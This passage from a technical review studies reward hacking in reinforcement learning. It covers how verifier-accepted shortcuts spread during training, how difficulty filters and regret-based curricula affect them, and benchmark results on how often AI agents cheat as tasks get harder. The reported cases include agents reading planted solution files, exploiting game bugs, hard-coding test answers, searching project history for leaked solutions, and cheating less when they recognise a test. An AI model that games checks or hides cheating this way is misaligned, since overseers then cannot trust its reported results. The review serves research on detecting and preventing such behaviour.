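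In the main experiment, the verifier accepts the correct answer to each problem and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems share a wrong answer. At one extreme, every problem has a different one, so the verifier might accept 97 for 7 × 8 and 83 for 7 × 9. At the other, it accepts 97 for all 64 problems. The verifier's error rate is the same in both cases, because it accepts one of the 99 wrong answers to each problem.

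Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples that included a few of these wrong answers. It then gave the correct answer 44% of the time. Its hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged 0.128 across the problems.

A known theoretical result supports the inheritance account. It concerns idealized training, which finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. Suppose the model answers 7 × 8 with 56 in 40% of attempts and with 97 in 10%, and the verifier accepts both. Idealized training multiplies the two probabilities by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With a factor of 7.4, the model answers 56 in 70% of attempts and 97 in 18%. Both answers become more common, but 97 still makes up a fifth of the accepted answers. This share, the hack fraction, can't change under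 idealized training, however many problems share the wrong answer.

### Why shared parameters change the mix

Real training takes many small steps and changes parameters that all the problems share. If the verifier accepts 97 as an answer to 7 × 8, the update makes 97 more likely on that problem and usually on other problems too. If the verifier rejects 97 on 6 × 9, that update makes 97 less likely on both problems.

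The pass rate, p, determines the size of these pushes. Before any division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a rejected one −p. Each problem also has a weight, which depends on how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on that problem affects the others. If A is the total weight of the problems where the verifier accepts the wrong answer, and R the total weight of those where it rejects it, the net push is proportional to

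A(1 − p) − Rp = A − (A + R)p

The push is positive, and a wrong answer becomes more common, when A/(A + R), the weighted share of problems that accept it, exceeds p, the model's pass rate. With equal weights, this is equivalent to the relative-payoff rule, because a shortcut passes more often than the average attempt exactly when it passes more often than an honest one.

If each of the 64 problems has a weight of 1, the net push is:

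| Problems that accept the wrong answer | Pass rate 0.3 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18 | −31 | −50 |
| 16 | −3 | −16 | −35 |
| 48 | +29 | +16 | −3 |
| 64 | +45 | +32 | +13 |

The threshold rises as the model improves, so training can strengthen a wrong answer early and weaken it later. A wrong answer must exceed the threshold by some margin to gain on the correct one, because training also strengthens the correct answer directly.

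The formula is approximate because it assumes the same pass rate on every problem and leaves out other effects that were about as large as the one it describes. Li and colleagues compared its predictions with the exact influence of other problems at several points early in training. With measured weights, it predicted the right direction for 93% of the averages over problems and 70% of individual cases. A simplified version that treats all problems alike, as the table does, was right for 71% of the averages and 53% of individual cases.

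### What happened in training

The main result fits the general pattern. When only one problem accepted each wrong answer, the hack fraction fell from 0.128 to 0.025, and the model's accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, it ended at 0.160, with an accuracy of 84%. The first change is clear, but the second is not, because the 0.160 has a standard error of 0.050. Half of the ten runs ended below about 0.11, and one reached 0.56.

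The direction of the change also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update:

| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, one problem accepts each wrong answer | Change, all 64 accept the same one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |

For the main result, Li and colleagues used the second row, which has the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best reward. A developer without access to the true accuracy might choose the same way. A learning rate three times as high earned practically the same reward in the last column but produced far more hacking. At every learning rate in the table, the wrong answer did better when more problems accepted it, but whether it grew or shrank depended on the learning rate. With GRPO and groups of eight, the change ranged from −0.10 to +0.66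 and crossed zero when about 27% of problems accepted the wrong answer.

To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted the wrong answer made almost no difference. Even when all 64 accepted it, the hack fraction fell by 0.09 and accuracy reached 96%.

The weights help explain why growth under GRPO began at 27%, well below the model's pass rate. The initial training had taught the model to give each wrong answer mainly on problems where the verifier would accept it. When a quarter of problems accepted an answer, those problems accounted for 68% of the answer's total probability. In another experiment, the starting model gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and training suppressed it even when half of the problems accepted it.

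This matters when repairing a verifier. Li and colleagues trained a model to give two kinds of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, one shared by all problems and one specific to each. They compared two repairs, each of which removed 64 pairs of a problem and a wrong answer. After training, the model's accuracy was 99% when the repair removed the shared answer and 91% when it removed the specific ones. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so the difference wouldn't have shown up in the training logs.

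Li and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may reconcile the two accounts, because Zhang's false positives each worked on one task, while the rewritten test in *Countdown-Code* worked on every task. They haven't measured the weights in either experiment, and their own evidence comes from one tiny network with planted errors. The mechanism also doesn't fully match Zhang's results, since the false positives persisted instead of declining.

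### What a filter does to the threshold

Li and colleagues trained on all 64 problems at every step and didn't study difficulty filters. The following inference from their threshold is not in the paper.

Without a filter, the pass rate rises as the model improves, so a shortcut has to work on a larger and larger share of tasks for the model to keep using it more often. Training moves from left to right in the table of pushes, and the wrong answer accepted on 48 problems eventually starts to become less common. If a filter keeps replacing mastered tasks with harder ones, the pass rate can stay near one half, and the model keeps giving that same wrong answer more often.

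Filters can hold the pass rate steady, as the one Bae and colleagues tested did. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes a method that adjusts difficulty to reach a target reward. With a target of 0.5, the average reward stayed near 0.5, and with a target of 0.2, it stayed around 0.2 for most of training. By the same reasoning, a shortcut could grow under the 0.2 target if it worked on just over a fifth of the tasks.

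A filter that holds the pass rate at 0.5 changes whether a shortcut grows or shrinks only in some cases. If the pass rate would otherwise have reached 0.9, shortcuts with a weighted share between 0.5 and 0.9 grow with the filter and shrink without it. A shortcut that works on a tenth of the tasks shrinks either way, while one that works on all of them grows either way but is reinforced five times as strongly at a pass rate of 0.5 as at 0.9. On a pool of mostly unsolved tasks, the filter would instead raise the pass rate, and so raise the weighted share a shortcut needs in order to grow.

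The inference depends on several assumptions, including that the pass rate without a filter rises through honest solutions. A shortcut that works on three quarters of the tasks can't by itself lift the pass rate above 0.75.

The model must also still try the shortcut occasionally on tasks it has mastered, and the filter must remove the resulting penalties. Dynamic sampling keeps these penalties, but the method in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, comes closer to removing them. After each pass through the data, it drops the problems on which every attempt succeeded and gives each only a 1% chance of returning, so the model can no longer be penalized for a shortcut on most mastered problems.

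The filter must also leave the shortcut's weighted share roughly unchanged. If the harder tasks have better tests, that share falls along with the pass rate, and the model may use the shortcut less after all.

Finally, the shortcut must be similar enough across tasks for an update on one to affect the others. Rewriting a test file probably meets this condition, since the same few lines work on every task, but Zhang's 55 different wrong programs probably don't. The simulator that Deng and colleagues built for larger coding models allows updates on one task to affect others, but nobody can read the weights from a list of 100 answers in that setting.

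## When training on failures removes a shortcut

A shortcut spreads when it works on enough of the training tasks, so training on tasks where it fails should remove it. Choosing tasks the model fails might turn up those tasks. The best evidence comes from games in which an agent learns the wrong goal.

### The corner and the cheese

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in levels where the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is still competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even if the reward is correct, because the training levels rarely or never show the difference between collecting the coin and going to its usual location.

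Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a simulated mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. They classify levels by whether the two goals come apart:

- On a non-distinguishing level, every strategy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Any maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
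- On a C-distinguishing level, at least one strategy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable return on the true goal by more than C. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

Going to the corner is a shortcut that works as well as looking for the cheese on non-distinguishing levels. If it always fails on distinguishing levels, where looking for the cheese always succeeds, its relative payoff is −α, where α is the share of distinguishing levels. The shortcut therefore never earns more reward than looking for the cheese, but if only 1% of levels are distinguishing, it lowers the mouse's average reward by only 0.01.

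### Two theorems

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average return, but real training rarely finds the exact maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore allow any strategy whose average return is within a tolerance, ε, of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and β is the share of levels the agent meets after training that are C-distinguishing.

Their first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, at least one of the allowed strategies pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training, and its return on the true goal satisfies

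return after training < best possible return − βC

The proof constructs a strategy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, within the tolerance ε. After training, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the strategy comes within 0.01 of the best return in training but loses more than 0.5 on every level afterwards.

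The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the objective behind the replay methods for game levels, where the agent minimizes its worst-case regret over every mix of levels the teacher could choose. If the agent gets within ε of the lowest achievable value, then

return after training ≥ best possible return − ε

This holds for any α and β. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after training. A mouse that ignores the cheese isn't within ε if it loses more than ε in reward on some level by doing so, because the teacher could choose that level every time.

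The first theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, not that training will find it. The second assumes much more successful training, because it is harder to be within ε of the best on every mix of levels than on average. It also requires a teacher that can find the worst levels. If the teacher's choice is up to δ short of the worst, the bound on the shortfall grows to ε + δ. The bound may grow further if the agent can't see the whole level, because the teacher can get stuck on levels like the T-mazes that Beukman and colleagues describe.

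### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games on a 13-by-13 grid:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
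| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate, especially in the third game. There, an agent with the wrong goal wastes time collecting more keys than it needs.

The share of distinguishing levels in the training mix ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs at zero and 100%. The reward always followed the true goal. The researchers compared three ways of choosing levels:

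1. Domain randomization draws levels at random from the mix.
2. Robust level replay is the 2021 method that learns only from replayed levels with high estimated regret.
3. ACCEL does the same but also edits the stored levels, for example by moving a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

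They ran the second and third methods with two measures of regret. One is the best return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus its latest average return there. The other replaces the agent's best return with the best possible return, calculated by a route-finding algorithm.

When trained on random levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed still did well on non-distinguishing levels and pursued the proxy goal effectively on distinguishing ones, so they didn't lack skill in general.

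Choosing levels by regret usually helped. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did with fewer. ACCEL with the exact measure of regret was highly robust in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was distinguishing. In most cases the teacher greatly increased the share of distinguishing levels in training, as the theory predicts.

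The regret-based runs took almost twice as long because scoring levels requires extra attempts. But extra training alone didn't close the gap in Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, random training gradually overcame the wrong goal after the usual 200 million steps. With even fewer, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The proxy goal was also unusually easy to learn in that game. The agent saw the maze as several layers, with the dish in six of them and the cheese in one. When the dish also appeared in only one layer, even random training was fairly robust. The proportion of distinguishing levels needed therefore depends partly on which goal is easier to learn.

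### Where regret still failed

Level replay can't store a distinguishing level until it has drawn one, so its protection weakened as these levels became rarer. ACCEL with its original edits had the same problem when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL learned the right goal even from such a mix.

Inaccurate estimates of regret caused a more serious failure. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random training when it estimated regret from the best return the agent had achieved so far. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high return on them by chance, and the estimate understated how much better the agent could do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think that ACCEL's ability to edit levels made this worse by giving it more ways to follow a misleading score.

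They also tried a teacher that chose the levels with the lowest return. Its agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels. Training on failures helps only if the agent could have succeeded, and in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of randomly drawn non-distinguishing levels.

### A pass rate of zero

Suppose the mouse always goes to the corner, so its pass rate is zero on any level with the cheese elsewhere. If the best possible return on such a level is 1, the mouse's regret is also 1, the highest possible value, so an ideal regret-based teacher would choose that level first. But the level's learnability is zero, so a trainer that ranks by learnability would put it last, along with impossible levels, and dynamic sampling would discard it.

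Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test learnability, but they say it might also help, to the extent that it favours distinguishing levels. The question matters because newer work, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), uses learnability instead of the usual regret estimates.

The result probably depends on how often the mouse finds the cheese by accident. Suppose a trainer scores 5,000 levels, of which 50 are distinguishing, and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The mouse solves each of the other levels 99% of the time, for a learnability of about 0.01. If it finds the cheese in 5% of its attempts at distinguishing levels, their learnability is about 0.05. With exact success rates, all 50 would be selected, and their share would rise from 1% to 50%. If the mouse never found the cheese there, none would be selected. The difference would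 be less clear with estimated success rates, because in ten attempts, one success on a distinguishing level gives the same score as one failure on any other level.

Practical regret estimates have a similar limitation. An estimate based on the agent's best return so far is zero on a level the agent has never solved. But after one success, the estimate stays high while the agent keeps failing, whereas learnability returns to zero if the current agent never succeeds.

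In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tried to find harder levels using the agent's own predictions. A level scores high if the agent expected a good result at some point in an attempt but then did worse. Because overoptimistic predictions can give an impossible level a high score, the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels on which the agent always pursues the wrong goal.

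Choosing such a level helps only if the optimizer can learn from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used PPO, which trains a network to predict reward. If that network predicts that the mouse will find cheese in the corner, failure counts as worse than expected and discourages the behaviour, at least until the network learns to predict failure. GRPO has no such network, so sixteen failures produce no reward signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training a model on 190 mathematics problems where all 512 of its initial attempts had received the same reward. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, rather than the reward, dominated the updates. Changing the filter alone therefore wouldn't give GRPO the benefit of selecting levels by regret.

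### When the verifier accepts the shortcut

The protection also depends on a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward reliably favours the true goal on distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual situations. If a shortcut exploits the verifier, the verifier accepts the shortcut's answers on exactly the tasks where it should reject them.

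In that case, minimizing regret can teach the shortcut, because the exploit may earn the highest reward available:

| Situation | Pass rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's wrong goal always fails, but the right goal would succeed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing can succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest work always fails, and the model hasn't found an exploit that always works | 0 | 1 | 0 |
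| The model uses that exploit every time | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ideal regret-based teacher treats the first and third situations alike, so in the third it would keep choosing the task until the model learned the exploit. Learnability is zero in all four situations, so a teacher that selects tasks by learnability would pass up the chance to correct a wrong goal, but it would also avoid training on an exploit that the model hasn't discovered.

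Supervised learning, which trains models on labelled examples, has a similar practice. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gave extra weight to examples that a first model had misclassified. This closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that was given every example's group. Wrong labels undermine this approach because they make correct predictions look like mistakes. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that randomly flipping 30% of the labels in a bird-recognition task lowered one such method's worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 52.9%.

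*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes giving extra weight to the few correct answers that dynamic sampling finds on hard prompts. The extra weight could help a model abandon a shortcut if those answers solve the task as intended, but it could also reinforce an exploit that produced them.

A better verifier can separate shortcuts from correct solutions on a task that was previously exploitable. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), an imperfect check led language models to learn shortcuts, while a stricter check, based on equivalent versions of the same problem, removed the incentive. For the calendar program, adding a hidden test for February 2024 would be enough, because the three-line program would fail it and a correct program would pass.

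Even if only some tasks have hidden tests that catch the shortcut, a difficulty filter could make those tests more effective. Suppose a model can solve all 1,000 tasks in a pool honestly but takes the shortcut in half of its attempts. The shortcut always passes on 950 tasks and always fails on the 50 with hidden tests. The model's overall pass rate is then 100% on the 950 and 50% on the 50, so a filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 20% and 80% keeps only the 50. This widens the gap in pass rate between honest attempts and the shortcut from 5 to 100 percentage points. Under GRPO, the other 950 tasks would produce no updates anyway because every attempt passes, so the filter would speed up the correction without changing its direction.

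This works only while the model still solves some tasks honestly. If it takes the shortcut in 99% of its attempts, the pass rate on the 50 tasks falls to 1%, and the window almost always excludes them. If the model always took the shortcut, dynamic sampling would discard those tasks too.

The correction also requires honest work to be about as reliable as the shortcut on the other tasks, as it is for the mouse when the cheese is in the corner. If honest attempts succeeded only half the time on every task, the pass rates would be 75% where the shortcut works and 25% where hidden tests catch it. The window would then keep all 1,000 tasks, and the shortcut would still earn 0.45 more than honest work.

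## How often models cheat as tasks get harder

The calculations so far treated the shortcut share, q, as given, but evaluations can measure it. Researchers give a trained model tasks of varying difficulty, each with a shortcut available, and count how often it cheats. The counts can show whether q is higher where the honest success rate, h, is lower, the pattern that made training on the unfiltered first pool strengthen the shortcut. Because researchers don't update the model between tasks, the counts describe its existing behavior, not what it would learn from training on hard tasks.

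### The same shortcuts, harder tasks

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* describes Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games with planted shortcuts. In its difficulty experiment, five models played three games at five levels each:

| Game | What changes | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks between pegs) | Disks | 3 | 7 |
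| 15-puzzle (put sliding tiles in order) | Random moves that scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

At every level, the model could search a folder that held a file with the solution, and it could exploit a bug in the game's code. Software recorded any use of the file or the bug, so the count didn't depend on a judge.

For most combinations of model and game, the cheating rate rose with every step up in difficulty. The rates appear only in a chart, and each is based on ten runs, so a single run changes a rate by ten percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that a model may open a file out of curiosity, but curiosity is a less likely explanation for some of the written reasoning. For example, one model with only two guesses at Wordle read the game's code, called the bug a "cheat mechanism" and decided to exploit it.

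*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through logs and speeding up a program. Every step of these jobs has a standard and a hard variant. The hard variant has more data, more decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on standard variants and 23 on hard ones. The benchmark used automatic rules to search each run's log for exploits, such as reading leftover grading data or faking an intermediate result.

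| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

All 13 models cheated at least slightly more on the hard variants. For a model with a low rate, the increase could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, cheated 1.2% of the time on the hard variants, which is below the upper confidence limit of 1.3% for its standard rate. But if difficulty made no difference, all 13 rates would rise only about once in 8,000 times.

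The two DeepSeek models in the table share a base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and R1-Zero cheated far more often on both variants. Thaman considers this strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with cheating, but says the comparison does not isolate its effect because the two training procedures differ in other ways.

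### Harder tasks or longer attempts

A hard task usually takes more steps, and each step is another chance to come across a flaw. Thaman's figures allow a rough check of this effect. If every tool call carried the same risk of an exploit, going from 12 calls to 23 would raise o3's rate from 11.8% to about 21%, and Thaman observed 19.6%. The same calculation for o1 gives 12.6%, and the observed rate was 12.4%. Length alone could therefore explain the rise in the models that cheat fairly often. It doesn't explain the rise in the four models with rates between 0.6% and 0.9% on standard variants, which reached 3.4% to 4.1% on hard variants when the calculation predicts less than 2% for each.

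Thaman also linked steps into chains where each step needs the previous step's output. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, and then jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Thaman thinks the jump occurs because the model can't test its own work on that step. If longer chains led to more exploits only by giving the model more chances to cheat, the rise should have been smoother, although each model attempted only five chains of each length.

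*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and recorded whether agents opened these files. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them. Roth and colleagues ran the agents on five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and sorted the tasks by the average time models needed to solve them honestly. Forty tasks took up to five minutes, 27 took five to fifteen minutes, and 22 took longer or weren't solved by any model.

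The agents cheated more on the harder tasks, even though the prompt in these runs included a general warning against hacking. The measure of difficulty is solving time, so this result alone can't separate difficulty from length. But in half of the runs with a hack, the first one came in the first quarter of the run, so many agents hadn't exhausted their honest options before they opened the files. The trend is also an average over all five models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone accounts for 52 of the 113 runs with a hack.

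### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

The logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* show more directly what a trainer would see. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name. A weak verifier checks only whether the answer gives every train the right direction, so it accepts the list. A strict verifier renames the trains first, so a real rule still works but the list doesn't. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes the weak verifier and fails the strict one.

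The 1,000 puzzles come in 20 levels of complexity, and the study tested 16 combinations of model and setting. It found 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. About three quarters of the shortcuts came from the small model GPT-5 Nano. Without it, only a few remain in the lower levels and nearly 130 in the higher ones, so the increase doesn't depend on that model.

However, 11 of the 16 combinations produced no shortcuts. They include every model that, as far as the researchers could tell, hadn't gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and some that had. Failing at the honest task isn't enough to make a model cheat, since OLMo-3 7B, which had gone through this training, solved practically none of the hardest puzzles and still never took the shortcut.

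For GPT-5 Nano, adding the honest solutions to the shortcuts gives the pass rate under the weak verifier:

| Levels | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Pass rate under the weak verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| 6–10 | 74% | 15% | 89% |
| 11–15 | 12% | 59% | 71% |
| 16–20 | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The honest success rate falls from 99% to 3% as the puzzles get harder, but the overall pass rate never drops below 71%. If these averages held for each puzzle, a filter that keeps puzzles with pass rates between 20% and 80% would discard the easier half, where the model mostly finds real rules, and keep the harder half, where it mostly lists the answers. However, the averages come from one attempt at each puzzle, so the pass rates of individual puzzles could be much closer to 0% or 100%.

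The study also tested GPT-5 mini on the same puzzles at low and high reasoning effort. With high effort, its honest success rate on the hardest quarter of the puzzles rose from 8% to 44%, and the number of shortcuts it took rose from 0 to 84. The model cheated more even though the puzzles had become easier for it. Longer reasoning may have given it more opportunities to notice the shortcut.

The study also includes a training experiment that varied the verifier but not the difficulty. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with each verifier, and scored both copies with both verifiers. In the copy trained with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the weak verifier's score kept rising while the strict verifier's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart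 on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

The comparison uses only one run per verifier, so the step at which the scores separate might vary between runs. Testing whether harder puzzles would make the scores separate earlier would require training runs that vary difficulty.

### When honest work can't succeed

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made h exactly zero in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written description and told the models to follow the description, so any program that passes the tests must break the instructions.

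GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks made from SWE-bench's software repairs, but only 2.9% of those made from LiveCodeBench, a set of short, self-contained problems. Passing required cheating in both sets, so a task's impossibility alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The SWE-bench tasks involved many files and gave the model more tools, which may have made cheating easier.

The instructions made an even larger difference. On another version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Repeated failure had a smaller effect. When models could submit several times and got feedback on failed tests, the average cheating rate on one version of the SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

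Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, found a similar effect of wording with a newer model. GPT-6 Astra was told to play chess against a top chess program as a test of its own ability, and it used a chess program in all 20 games. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it played five games without such help and lost. Both results came from a nearly unwinnable task, so whether a model cheats on such a task can depend on how clearly the rule is stated.

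Some tasks are impossible by accident. Nine problems in EvilGenie had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Gabor and colleagues compared them with the 145 sound problems. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded answers on 44% of the faulty problems and 0.7% of the sound ones, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so on 33% and 2.1%. The differences are large, but the rates on the faulty problems come from only four cases for Codex and three for Claude Code.

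A result from machine-learning tasks points the other way. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), seven agents built prediction models from tables of artificial data and tried to get the best score on a public test set. In two of the three tasks, an agent can make honest progress by finding a real pattern, but it can also match test rows to related rows in the training data, which gives a better public score but doesn't work on new data. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so honest work can't do better than 50%.

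| Task | Can honest work improve the score? | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Rows from the same source in both sets | Yes | 82.5% |
| Near-copies of test rows in the training set | Yes | 72.5% |
| Labels that are coin flips | No | 16.3% |

The agents cheated least on the third task, where they had nothing to gain from honest work. This task also had the least convenient shortcut, because there were no related rows to copy and an agent had to fit its predictions to the labels in the public test set. The low rate partly reflects the definition of cheating. Agents often read the test labels, which the instructions ruled out using, but this counted as cheating only if the final solution exploited them. The two language models that judged the runs disagreed most on this task, with cheating rates of 11.7% and 21.0%.

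Averaged over the three tasks, the cheating rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues expect that larger tables make the honest pattern easier to find, although cheating didn't fall this way on the task with rows from the same source.

A larger table can also make the shortcut less effective. In the coin-flip task, the public test set holds a fifth of the rows. With 100 rows it has only 20 labels, and the scores of random guesses typically vary by about 11 percentage points, so an agent can get a high score by guessing a few times. With 100,000 rows, the scores vary by only about a third of a point. A fall in s could therefore explain the trend on that task without any change in h.

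### Newer models and fixed benchmarks

Newer models may cheat less on a benchmark because they are more honest, or because they can now solve its tasks. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less on EvilGenie than its less capable ones. They caution that because the set of problems is fixed, they can't rule out that cheating has only moved to harder tasks.

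Later results are consistent with that caution. Roth and colleagues tested four newer models on three benchmarks. The models cheated on at most 2% of EvilGenie's problems and on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench's tasks. In Terminal Bench, they opened the planted files in 23% to 45% of tasks when the prompt contained no warning. The three benchmarks offer different shortcuts, so these results don't prove that difficulty explains the differences. Impossible tasks are useful for comparisons over time because they don't become easier as models improve.

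Some models from late 2026 have very low cheating rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% on a tracker run by the safety firm Gray Swan. The tracker uses 25 fixed scenarios, so the results don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would change on harder tasks.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on an unfinished benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. A low rate may partly mean that the model has recognized the test, however. In one environment where Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, adding a sentence that described it as a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. On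 a programming task from another benchmark, with the target raised so that it was no longer easy to reach, Fable 5.2 cheated again. That is only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) chose tasks with something close to a difficulty filter, measuring how much the reward varied over repeated attempts and selecting 20 challenging tasks from three large software projects. Recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, then attempted each task three times in an environment from which Gui had removed any trace of the solution.

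Nearly every model looked for the solution anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history first and then other parts of the system. More models tended to search on harder tasks. Gui didn't test an unfiltered set of tasks, so the study can't show how much the selection raised the rate. The criteria also include some actions an honest engineer might take, such as listing the installed software. Gui believes models learned to search this way from training environments that leaked the answers, but the study doesn't test this.

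### Making shortcuts harder

How often models cheat may depend on the difficulty of the shortcut as well as the difficulty of the task. Hack-Verifiable TextArena hid the solution to a Wordle game at six levels of difficulty, ranging from a file whose location was stated in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Models cheated less as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models used the solution every time when the prompt included its location, and never when they had to look for it.

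Thaman made four changes to the Reward Hacking Benchmark: putting leftover grading data out of the model's reach, protecting the grader, randomizing details such as file names, and verifying each step of the work. Together, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference that chance could explain. Each change alone reduced exploits by only 20% to 42%.

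In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks, but they could still write code that recognized particular tests.

Hardening also may not remove a model's inclination to cheat, as the fruitless searches in Gui's environment show. Thaman expects hardening to help less as models learn to find subtler exploits.

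## Training experiments that changed task difficulty

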